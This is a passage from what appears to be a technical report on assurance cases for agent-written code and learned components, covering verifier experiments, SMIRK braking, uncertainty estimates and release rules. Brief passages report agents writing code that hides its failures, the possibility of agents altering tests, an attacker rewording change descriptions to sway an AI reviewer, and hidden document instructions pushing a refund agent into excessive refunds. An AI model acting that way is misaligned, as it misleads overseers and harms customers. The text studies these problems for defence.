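Sion and April tested the two phases in an experiment whose hypotheses and methods they registered beforehand. The verifiers worked directly from specifications, so the experiment did not test how well contracts or reports work.

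The experiment used three small Python web services, each with ten requirements. Sion and April wrote the document and payment service, which had 14 planted faults. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service with 17 planted faults, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault was one small change to a correct program, and each was missed by the visible tests but caught by the hidden tests.

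The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a specification and the visible tests, and then wrote a program and its own tests. Verifiers in a fresh context, meaning without access to the builder's conversation, wrote further tests. After five runs per service, these were the shares of planted faults that each set of tests detected:

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
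| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, Phase A only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, Phase B only | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The registered comparison was between the builder's tests and the same model's tests from both phases. The verifier detected 11 faults more often than the builder did and one fault less often, and the other 34 were ties. If the two were equally good, each of the 12 untied faults would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, would be:

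2 × (12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006

So the improvement is unlikely to be luck, but it is uneven. On the loan service, the builder's tests and the verifier's tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

In the payment service, each payment request carries a key so that the service can recognise a retry and avoid charging twice. The key must be tied to the user rather than the login session, or a user who logs in again and retries could pay twice. The builder's program handled this correctly in every run, but the builder's tests never checked this. Two planted faults tied such keys, or the markers for paging through results, to the session. The builder's tests missed these faults in all ten opportunities, and the verifier's tests from both phases caught them in six.

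Sion and April conclude that Phase A contributes most to fault detection. When one verifier went through both phases, 27 detections came only from Phase A tests, 7 only from Phase B tests and 186 from both. But this count favours Phase A, since the verifier already had those tests when it started Phase B and only needed to add to them. When the phases were used separately, Phase B detected slightly more faults than Phase A.

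Phase A has a clearer advantage in finding ambiguities. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the document service, such as whether a search should treat upper- and lower-case accented letters as the same. The verifier raised that question in four of five runs when it used Phase A alone. The builder and the verifier that used Phase B alone never raised it. None of them asked whether an administrator may read every document.

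The builder's tests did much better here than any agent's tests in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues. The services were far smaller and the faults were different, so the two percentages aren't comparable. But the results suggest the planted-fault experiment may understate how much an agent leaves untested in a large application.

### Whether a different model helps

In the last row of the results, GPT-5.5 detected no more faults than the builder's own tests. This is surprising, because a model from another company should miss different faults. Compared with the verifier that shared the builder's model, GPT-5.5 did worse on 13 faults and better on none. Since the experiment compares only one pair of models, it can't separate the effect of changing the provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also processed only about 70,000 tokens (units of text) per program, whereas the other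 verifier processed 126,000. The result shows that changing the provider isn't enough by itself to improve fault detection, but model diversity could still help.

The evidence is better on whether different agents make different mistakes when they write programs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently implement the same specification and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written in three programming languages by agents from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million random tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

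Diversity still reduced the average number of failures in the million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among three with average failure probability p would fail with a probability of at most about 3p², which is less than one failure in a million tests. Dependence between the programs therefore explains nearly all of the 131 failures.

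Programs can fail in different ways because of the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a programming problem on which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, although most of the programs contained the same underlying mistake. A team that wants an independent verifier should therefore clear up ambiguous sentences in the specification first, because a second model may misinterpret them in the same way.

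### Correct programs that the tests blocked

A verifier can also misread the specification and write a false oracle, meaning a test that rejects correct behaviour. Genuine false oracles made up 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests in Sion and April's experiment. That sounds negligible, but a release rule that requires every test to pass multiplies the effect. If each of 100 independent tests has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them blocks a correct program is:

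1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

A defect in the researchers' test harness, the software that ran the tests, added to the problem. Some tests were written to run several times with different values, but the harness called them without any. They crashed on every program, and the harness recorded each crash as a failure. Of the 323 verifier tests that seemed to be invalid, 282 had this problem. The builder exposed the defect by rejecting the supposed counterexamples and explaining what was wrong with them.

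Sion and April later ran the affected tests properly and counted again how often each set of tests would have blocked one of the 15 correct programs:

| Who wrote the tests | Blocked at first | Blocked after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, Phase A only | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, Phase B only | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, both phases | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 4 | 0 |

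The builder's zero is to be expected, since it had worked on each program until its own tests passed. After Sion and April removed every test that the correct reference program failed, two blocks remained. Both came from tests requiring the service to accept passwords with characters that a computer can't encode. The specification doesn't cover whether the service should accept such passwords, and the reference program happens to accept them.

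Recall, the share of faulty programs that the tests would block, matters more for release. The experiment couldn't measure it because every final program passed all the hidden tests. The planted faults are only a partial substitute, since they may differ from the mistakes agents make. The experiment therefore measured the drawbacks of using the verifier's tests as a release gate but not the benefit. Sion and April recommend showing whoever decides on release which tests failed and which of those the builder disputes, so that the decision doesn't rest on a single "block" verdict.

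### What human reviewers check

Someone has to settle those disputes, and many teams also expect people to review the code itself, although most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues thought that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. The same survey asked how they review generated code:

| Method | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the changed lines | 56% |
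| Try to understand the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Ask another developer | 21% |
| Use another AI tool | 12% |

Fifty-five percent of the developers reported that review becomes difficult when a change is large or affects several files. Half of the developers sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would have taken too long. A signed code review may therefore not show that anyone understood the code.

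Code review also misses what an agent does while it works, such as running commands or reading secret files, because these actions may leave no trace in the code. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who said they carefully checked most or all of the code often let at least one kind of action through without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a log, an assurance case can't easily show that the agent did not change the tests or their settings. The survey relies on self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be reasonable.

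Reviewers may also need to look for different faults in code written by agents. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that agents tend to write code that hides its own failures, such as a function that reports "ok" even if it failed to save some data. He ran an automatic scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, and it reported 1.8 times as many serious findings per AI file (0.435 versus 0.242). These are not confirmed faults, because the scanner looks for suspicious patterns, some of which are intentional. Parris also designed the checks around his own hypothesis. When he used a language model as the reviewer instead, it reported one problem for every 44 the scanner reported, so either the model missed a great deal or the scanner raised many false alarms.

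The description of a change can also sway an AI reviewer's verdict, according to research by Mitropoulos and colleagues that Zinovyeva and colleagues cite. An attacker who repeatedly reworded the description and tested each version on a private copy of the reviewer succeeded every time. A reviewing agent that reads the builder's explanation of the code can be swayed in the same way, even if the builder means no harm.

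### The healthcare platform and its checks

Ferris and Bonilla describe what a person can still control when agents do both the coding and the reviewing. The operator of their healthcare platform couldn't review code. She approved each plan before an agent carried it out. A separate agent then reviewed the result in a fresh context, and she tried the new version on a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to live patient data.

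"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. For important checks, she had the original failure recreated to confirm that the check would catch it, which is mutation testing on a small scale.

Over six months, the project accumulated many such checks, mostly in response to incidents and reviews. Ferris and Bonilla compared them with 84 items from three public lists of security weaknesses and the US security rule for health data, none of which had been used to create the checks. The checks covered 69 of the items (82%). This is a good result for somebody without training in software engineering, but it means only that checks for those problems existed, not that the platform was secure. The models may also have learned the public lists in training.

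Several of the checks gave false reassurance or caused damage themselves. Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these incidents:

| Question to ask about a check | What went wrong on the platform |
|---|---|
| Does it observe the result that matters? | Monitors confirmed steps in the backup process, not that a usable backup existed. |
| Did it run? | An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure. |
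| Do missing results stay visible? | A report left out checks that returned no result when it calculated the pass rate. |
| What can it set in motion? | A monitor mistook a long-running task for a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted operations. |

The clearest failures were in things the operator couldn't see, such as backups and audits. She could judge a page or a payroll form by trying it, but for everything else she relied on reports from software that agents had also written.

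The third question also applies to Sion and April's harness, which counted tests it couldn't run as failures and so blocked correct programs. The platform's report made the opposite error by ignoring missing checks, which made the system look healthier than it was. Both should have recorded "did not run" as a separate result. In an assurance case, a claim that depends on such a test would then remain unsupported until somebody fixed the test and ran it again.

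## Evidence for components learned from data

Most evidence about generated code comes from comparing the code with a specification. A learned component rarely has a full specification, so its assurance case has to justify both the data used in place of one and the test results.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such a case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the method for engineers. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the example of a road-sign detector. Both focus on components that learn from labelled examples before release, and the later one is not mainly about large language models.

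### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS begins after engineers have analysed the hazards of the whole system and decided what the learned component must do to control them. Each stage has an argument template in GSN, which the team fills in with its own claims and evidence:

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Doubt that typically remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the stated environment. | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's role | The allocated requirements may be wrong. |
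| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements on the model capture the allocated ones. | The requirements and a record of their validation | A model could meet every number and still cause harm. |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to train and test a model against those requirements. | Data requirements, three separate data sets, validation results | Nobody may have listed an important condition. |
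| 4. Learning | The trained model meets the requirements on the developers' own test data. | A development log and internal test results | Developers may have tuned the model to these tests. |
| 5. Verification | The model also meets them on data that had no influence on training. | Independent tests, sometimes proofs | The new data may share the old data's gaps. |
| 6. Deployment | The complete system meets its safety requirements with the model built in. | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | Real use may differ from the test scenarios. |

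AMLAS records the first doubt as an explicit assumption, which the safety case for the whole system has to support. The stages also form a loop. If verification shows that a model fails at night, for example, the team may have to collect more data or rewrite the requirements.

### From a requirement to test images

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network analyses the camera image. If the network detects a pedestrian and a monitor accepts the image, the car brakes at full power.

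The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can usually still brake. It might also brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking, and the driver can do almost nothing about a sudden stop. One line of the case runs as follows:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. |
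| Component requirement | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than four seconds away. |
| Measurable requirement | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian found in the operating conditions. |
| Data | 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight pedestrian figures |
| Test | Images of three figures that the developers did not use, tested by another company's engineers |

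The 7% limit applies to single images, but SMIRK analyses ten images a second. A separate requirement therefore covers sequences of five images: in 99% of them, the network may miss a pedestrian at most once. If each image had an independent 7% chance of a miss, the share of sequences with two or more misses would be:

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.042

So a network that only just met the first requirement would fail the second. Real misses probably cluster because consecutive images look alike, and this clustering could make the result worse.

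To claim that the data are sufficient, a team needs something to check them against. Borg and colleagues removed the word "sufficient" from the data requirements they had adopted from earlier work and wrote more specific ones. One requires images of pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The generated scenarios use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so none has a pedestrian standing still, although at least three of the later system tests do. That gap would have been much harder to notice if the requirement had been for "a sufficient range of speeds".

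The team used three pedestrian figures for development, two others for internal tests and another three for verification. The verification figures were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Testing on a child after training only on adults is harder, and more informative, than testing on new pictures of a familiar figure. But all the figures came from one simulator's catalogue and appeared on the same kind of road in clear daylight, so the tests give no evidence of how SMIRK performs on real camera images. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

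They planned separate results for eight subsets of the verification data, including distant pedestrians, running pedestrians, men, women and children. This can expose a weakness that the overall result hides. But the data contain only one adult figure of each sex, so a difference between the results for men and women could just as well come from their clothes.

For the complete system, the team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 combinations, aiming to include every pair of values, such as a child and a diagonal path, at least once. But six pedestrian figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can't include them all. Only one of the listed scenarios has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car.

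### A monitor for unfamiliar images

SMIRK also has a monitor that should reject images unlike the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor calculates:

error = average of (original value − rebuilt value)² over the whole image

If the error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the image and SMIRK does not brake. Borg and colleagues chose this threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number known to be unusual.

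The monitor gave highly unreliable results for objects less than 10 metres away, so the team switched it off at that range. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers those 10 metres in about half a second.

The monitor analyses an image only after the first network has detected a pedestrian, so it can prevent ghost braking but cannot detect a pedestrian the network missed. It can also cause a miss, because SMIRK keeps treating an object as an anomaly once the monitor has rejected it. If the monitor rejected a real pedestrian who looked odd in one image, SMIRK would not perform emergency braking for that person, however clear the later images were.

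The unfamiliar objects in the tests were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Success with these would be weak evidence that the system can handle a deer or a fallen branch. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of such simulated negative examples among their main lessons.

### Where uncertainty enters

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain why results like these do not translate directly into safety. Ideally, a team would show that:

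P(output meets the safety guarantee, given that the operating assumptions hold) ≥ required probability

To calculate the left side, the team would need to know how often every possible input occurs in use. In practice it has a sample, often weights each item equally, and measures a related property, such as the share of pedestrians detected. The estimated failure rate differs from the real one for several reasons.

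People may not have settled what a learned component should do. Burton and Herd give the example of a pedestrian, which nobody has completely defined. One remedy is to require the component to detect all obstacles, human or not, which makes that definition unnecessary. SMIRK's system requirement would then have to change too, because braking for an animal currently counts as ghost braking.

The data may have wrong labels, and the recordings may come from different places than the eventual users. Simulated images have accurate labels, but they increase the risk that the data don't match reality.

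SMIRK's developers compare the box that the network draws around a pedestrian with the correct box. They count a detection as correct if the overlap is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. In one test image, the network found the pedestrian but drew too small a box, and the overlap was only 30% of that area. This counts as a false positive even though braking would have been right, so the false-positive rate does not measure the rate of ghost braking.

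A learned component can score well on a metric and still behave unsafely. Paterson and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that identifies a sign correctly but gets its position wrong. The car stops abruptly on the main carriageway, although the sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway. A metric that checked only the sign's label would score the identification as correct.

For the listening kettle, more recordings from the same kitchens would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. Burton and Herd treat doubts about whether the evidence is complete, and about how the world produces the inputs, as separate levels of uncertainty. It may be impossible to give reliable numbers for the last level.

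Some uncertainty will remain whatever the team does. Burton and Herd expect realistic learned components always to make some errors, and think nobody can perfectly describe the inputs that a self-driving car will meet. A system also cannot manage complete ignorance from within, they argue, so somebody with outside knowledge has to notice the problem. They do not rule out convincing cases, but say the prospects depend on how far the operating conditions can be restricted. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, proposes extensions to conventional assurance that together "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

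### Weighting failures by expected use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, offer a way to calculate the failure probability of a component that sorts inputs into classes. They divide the possible inputs into m small cells. For each cell i, they estimate the probability uᵢ that the next input falls into it and the probability fᵢ that the component misclassifies such an input. The overall probability of a misclassification is:

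f = u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uₘfₘ

Their cells are tiny, but three large ones are enough to show how the formula works. Suppose the requirement for the listening kettle is that the network misses at most 1% of empty kettles, and the team has these invented estimates:

| Cell | Share of use | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet kitchen | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.00070 |
| Running water or conversation | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.00145 |
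| Kettle thick with limescale | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.00400 |
| All use | 1.00 | | 0.00615 |

The network meets the requirement with an average miss rate of about 0.6% across the whole market, but it misses two out of five empty kettles with thick limescale. In a town with hard water, thick limescale might be present in half of all uses. If the other two cells keep their relative sizes, the average miss rate there would be about 20%. A case that cites only the 0.6% would badly mislead readers about that town. The team could prevent this by setting a limit for every cell as well as for the average.

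Dong and colleagues demonstrate their method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The closest points from different classes were 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. They estimated each cell's expected use from the density of collected points around it, and its failure probability by testing the network on random points inside it. If a cell contained points from both classes, they cautiously set its failure probability to 1.

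The method depends on six assumptions:

- Inputs from different classes are always some minimum distance apart, and the data are good enough to estimate it.
- The collected data reflect actual use.
- All inputs in a small enough cell belong to the same class.
- In every cell, the network does better than random guessing.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates for different cells, and for use and failure, are independent.

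Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail, because developers often collect similar amounts of data for each class. For example, half of the kettle recordings might be of empty kettles, which doesn't match how people use kettles.

The fourth assumption causes more trouble in cells without data, where nobody knows the right answer. There, Dong and colleagues treat the network's most common answer to random inputs as correct. If the network consistently gives the same wrong answer in such a cell, the estimated failure probability will be close to zero. The method may therefore underestimate failure most in the cells the team knows least about. Using the cautious value of 1 for these cells too would avoid this, but with many empty cells the result might be too high to be useful.

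Images have far too many possible cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to its main features, estimate expected use from the compressed data, and test a random sample of small regions around real images. The result is an estimate based on a sample, and it excludes regions far from any collected image.

### Performance by situation

Larger categories are easier for people to interpret. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate estimate for each. It uses subjective logic, so every estimate includes a measure of how little evidence there is.

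They tested a neural network that detects objects in 10,000 pictures from a public collection of driving scenes. Recall here is the share of people in the pictures that the network detected:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
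| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall recall does not show the problem in fog. Herd and colleagues also combined the situations into a single estimate that accounts for how often each occurs. This estimate had the same expected recall, 0.653, and its uncertainty was 21 times as high but still only 0.0017. It doesn't show the problem either, so an engineer has to look at the separate rows to find it.

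Herd and colleagues place fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where recall seems adequate but uncertainty is high, and recommend restricting use there or collecting more data. But if the network detected 65% of people in fog, and the detections were independent, it would detect five or fewer out of 22 only about once in 16,000 such samples. Detections of people in the same picture are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, but it still suggests that the network needs improving.

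With very little data, the estimate mainly reflects the starting assumption. The test pictures contained one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. The estimated recall is 0.333, because the method starts from 0.5 and a single miss can't lower it very far. An assurance case should give the number of test examples next to such an estimate.

Situations also have to be narrow enough that performance is roughly constant within each. "Fog" is too broad, because it covers both light mist and conditions in which a driver can barely see the road. But six factors with three values each make 729 situations, most of which would have hardly any data. To claim that the data are sufficient, the team therefore has to justify how finely it divided the conditions, as well as the number of examples in each situation.

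### Uncertainty estimates while the system runs

Engineers can use these estimates before release, and a system can also use them during operation. An uncertainty wrapper is software around a trained network that reports, with each answer, an upper limit on the probability that the answer is wrong. It bases this limit on observable factors, such as background noise, and on how often the network failed under similar conditions in separate test data.

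The network's own confidence score is no substitute for other evidence because, as Burton and Herd point out, it may not match the actual probability of being correct. For example, SMIRK's network reports a pedestrian when its score exceeds 0.448. The developers chose that threshold to limit false positives, so it does not mean that the network is right 44.8% of the time.

For the listening kettle, a wrapper could use the background noise and the number of boils since the last descaling. With 95% upper limits, its table might look like this:

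| Conditions | Failures in test recordings | Limit that the wrapper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet kitchen | 5 of 5,000 | 0.002 |
| Running water or conversation | 10 of 2,000 | 0.0085 |
| Thick limescale | 4 of 10 | 0.70 |

The kettle can then follow a rule: if the limit is above 0.01, ignore the network and switch off after a fixed time. In the assurance case, this replaces a claim about average performance with a narrower one, that the network fails at most once in a hundred times when the kettle relies on it. The new claim needs three side-claims:

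- The wrapper recognises the conditions correctly.
- The test recordings represent each set of conditions.
- The fixed time is safe.

An experiment by Herd and colleagues shows why the first matters. They deliberately labelled some results from clear days as fog at dawn. Even small amounts of this mislabelled data noticeably raised the estimated recall in fog, because there were few genuine fog observations to outweigh it. A wrapper that classifies a kettle with heavy limescale as clean would likewise give 0.002 when the limit should be 0.70.

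The limits can also be wrong. A 95% limit is too low about one time in twenty, so a wrapper with a hundred sets of conditions would probably have several limits that are too low. The team should check the finished wrapper on fresh recordings by grouping answers with similar reported limits and counting how often the network fails in each group.

### Conditions that nobody tested

Cells, situations and wrappers all sort inputs by differences that somebody has thought of or that appear in the data. If the kettle's makers had never heard of limescale, they would not have discovered the problem through any of these methods. This limitation is the main objection to evidence from test data, and there are three common replies.

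One option is to restrict use. SMIRK's operating conditions are limited to clear daytime weather, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. These limits make a complete test plan conceivable, and Burton and Herd recommend starting with strict limits and relaxing them as observations accumulate. But the limits must be enforced. A factory can fence off an area, whereas a car on a public road would have to detect a second pedestrian or dirt on its camera and respond safely. Restrictions also work only for factors that the team knows about. For example, the team would not prohibit a new kind of worktop in the instruction leaflet unless it suspected that the worktop changes the kettle's sound.

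Burton and Herd raise three doubts about avoiding this problem with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't require anyone to list those inputs in advance. First, a team that can't fully define familiar inputs can't define unfamiliar ones either. Second, truly unfamiliar events are rare, so tests of the monitor depend on examples the team invents, like SMIRK's cones and pyramids. Third, the network may fail mainly for reasons other than unfamiliar inputs, in which case even a perfect monitor would prevent few failures.

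Experience with monitors in real use is also limited. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and similar mechanisms for learned components. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings. An assurance case can't cite the presence of a monitor as evidence that it works, although these findings don't show that monitors fail.

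Redundancy is the strongest reply where a simple backup exists, such as the kettle's thermal fuse. If the fuse fails at most once in a thousand times, the kettle would overheat no more often than that, even under an unforeseen condition that made the network fail every time. The case can then omit the claim that the recordings represent every kitchen. The fuse must still be independent of the network, so engineers should test it under conditions far worse than they expect. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a backup without machine learning can reduce what must be shown about the learned component. They also allow a person to serve as the backup, but want the case to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

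A second sensor is a backup only if it can trigger the brake on its own. SMIRK brakes only if both the radar and the camera network detect something. If the radar missed 1% of pedestrians and the network 7%, independently of each other, SMIRK would miss about 7.9%, more than either alone. If either could trigger the brake, SMIRK would miss only 0.07%, but the car would also brake at full power for every traffic cone that the radar detected in its path. A kettle can switch off whenever there is doubt, which causes only a short delay. A car has no equally harmless response, so its safety case depends much more on how well the tests cover the conditions on the road.

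## Turning the case into a release decision

When the tests, proofs and reviews are finished, an assurance case usually contains well-supported claims, a few open ones and some accepted doubts. Somebody then has to decide whether to release the system. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases for AI systems and found that this step is often vague. Many cases conclude that a system is no worse than a comparator without stating how safe the comparator is or how large a difference would matter.

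### Three separate records

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a method for release decisions that keeps three records apart. His example is an invented customer-service agent that can start refunds:

| Record | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Counts, ranges of uncertainty and logs | None of 25 forced attempts to pay an excessive refund succeeded. |
| Evidence assessment | The status of each claim, with reasons | The claim that the system stops such refunds is unresolved, because 25 attempts are too few. |
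| Deployment decision | What the system may do, who authorised it and until when | The agent may run only in a sandbox, cut off from real payments. |

It takes more than a passed test to support a claim, and authorising release is a further decision even when the claim is supported. If the only record is the word "approved", a later reader can't tell whether the team resolved a doubt or overruled it.

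In the example, hidden instructions in a document led the agent to request an excessive refund in 3 of 20 tests. This refuted the claim that such instructions can't override the refund policy. The team then added a check on the payment server, which the agent can't bypass, and none of 60 new forced attempts succeeded. The upper limit on the failure rate was 6%, below the 10% the team had set beforehand for a small pilot.

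Srivastava's rules still block full release because the case includes an absolute ban on unauthorised refunds, and nobody has evidence from realistic operation that the system obeys it. The agent may handle only 5% of customer requests, for 30 days. Counting incidents can't show that unauthorised refunds never happen, so the team would need a proof about the server's check or a claim about how often they happen. Even then, the rules taken literally would still block release, because the agent can still be tricked by hidden instructions, which refutes the first claim. The team would have to replace that claim with one about completed payments.

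Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

### Criteria that cannot offset one another

A team could combine safety, quality and cost into one weighted score and release any system that scores high enough. A large saving could then make up for a security hole. Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, prevent this with gates, which are criteria that a system must meet whatever its other merits. Their software decides whether a new version of a question-answering system, in which a language model answers from retrieved documents, may replace the current one:

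release ⇔ all hard gates pass ∧ lower limit of quality change ≥ −δ ∧ (upper limit of cost change < 0 ∨ upper limit of delay change < 0)

Here δ is the largest loss of quality that the team will accept. The hard gates cover problems such as leaked test data, security failures and missing records of where the evidence came from. The team may use a weighted score to rank the versions that pass, but a high score can't make up for a failure.

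On HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from several documents, the cheaper version lost more quality than the margin allowed, so the software blocked it. On another set, the software selected a cheaper version of equal quality, but the gains were unstable in related experiments with generated answers.

The formula has two weaknesses. A version that costs less but takes three times as long would pass, unless the team adds a gate for delay. Small losses can also accumulate. If δ is one percentage point and each version is compared only with the one before, ten releases could together lose ten points. Also comparing every candidate with the same early version would prevent that.

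The release decision should also include a gate for usefulness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, treats capability and safety as properties that can't replace each other. A high average success rate may hide rare but severe failures, and a robot that refuses every task is safe but useless.

Teams should fix the criteria before they see the results. Otherwise they can choose a limit just above the failure rate they measured, or a metric on which the system happens to do well. Suppose a system is unacceptable on each of 20 independent metrics and has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. The chance that it passes at least one is:

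1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) lists what a team should specify for each requirement: the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. If the team leaves out the population, for example, it can later exclude the users for whom the system did badly. If an acceptance limit turns out to be unreasonable, the team can change it, but it then needs fresh tests because the old results prompted the change.

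### Why a score below the limit is not enough

Lee and colleagues illustrate statistical reasoning with a system whose estimated risk score is 0.18. The organisation's limit is 0.25, so it accepts the system. The example doesn't state how uncertain the score is. If the score were the proportion of tests that failed, the decision would depend on the number of tests. The one-sided 95% upper limit for 18 failures in 100 is the value of p that solves:

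P(at most 18 failures in 100 tests, if the failure probability is p) = 0.05

| Test result | Proportion | Upper limit | At most 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 failures in 100 | 0.18 | 0.255 | No |
| 17 failures in 100 | 0.17 | 0.244 | Yes |
| 180 failures in 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.201 | Yes |

A true failure rate slightly above 0.25 is compatible with the result after 100 tests, but not after 1,000 tests with the same proportion of failures. If the score is an expert's rating or a mixture of measurements, this calculation doesn't apply, and the case must justify the uncertainty in some other way. Elsewhere in the same article, Lee and colleagues do require confidence intervals, including in their template for systems whose hazards emerge during testing.

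In the case study, an AI system replaces one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. Two human reviewers disagreed in 3.0% of cases, and a human and the AI in 2.8%. With 200 cases, that difference is less than half a case. The result can help show that the new process isn't much worse, but the difference is far too small to show an improvement.

The criterion must also specify whether the confidence limit is one-sided or two-sided. Srivastava calculates that 29 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 10%, using a one-sided 95% limit. His refund example uses two-sided intervals, whose upper end after 29 clean tests is about 12%, so the team would need 36 clean tests. Thirty clean tests would therefore pass only under the one-sided limit, and many release rules don't specify which limit to use.

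### Outcomes between yes and no

If the whole interval is below the limit, the system meets the criterion. If the whole interval is above the limit, the system almost certainly fails, and more testing would waste time. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive, and more tests may settle it. Krueger and colleagues have a separate verdict for each case and a fourth, "block", for when nobody can evaluate the release safely, for example because test data leaked.

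Srivastava distinguishes five decisions:

| Decision | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Operate within the stated limits. |
| Restrict | Operate only for a stated purpose, population, amount of use and period. |
| Escalate | Refer the decision to somebody with more authority. |
| Remediate | Fix the problem and test again before extending operation. |
| Stop | Withdraw the system or the capability. |

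A restriction must stop the harm that the open claim is about. Letting an agent handle only 5% of requests limits how many customers it can harm, but each of those customers faces the same risk as before. When the possible harm is severe or irreversible, Srivastava therefore requires a control outside the model, such as the new check on the payment server, and evidence that the control works.

Staged release is meant to gather evidence while few people are exposed. Each stage needs its own limits, a rule for withdrawing the system, and an end date. Without an end date, a pilot can become permanent because nobody ends it.

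A team that asks for more evidence should decide in advance how much. If it keeps adding tests and stops as soon as the upper limit drops below the threshold, an unacceptable system gets many chances to pass, and its overall chance of being released is higher than the calculated 5%.

### A release rule for a clinic's messages

Suppose a clinic's patients send messages through an app. A learned classifier marks each message as urgent or routine. A module written by a coding agent alerts the nurse on duty to urgent messages and puts the others in a queue for the next working day. Receptionists currently do the sorting and miss about 5% of urgent messages. Before testing, the clinic adopts a release rule with five conditions:

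1. No claim that the top claim depends on still needs support.
2. The team has refuted, addressed or formally accepted every defeater.
3. In every operating condition, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of urgent messages missed is at most 5%.
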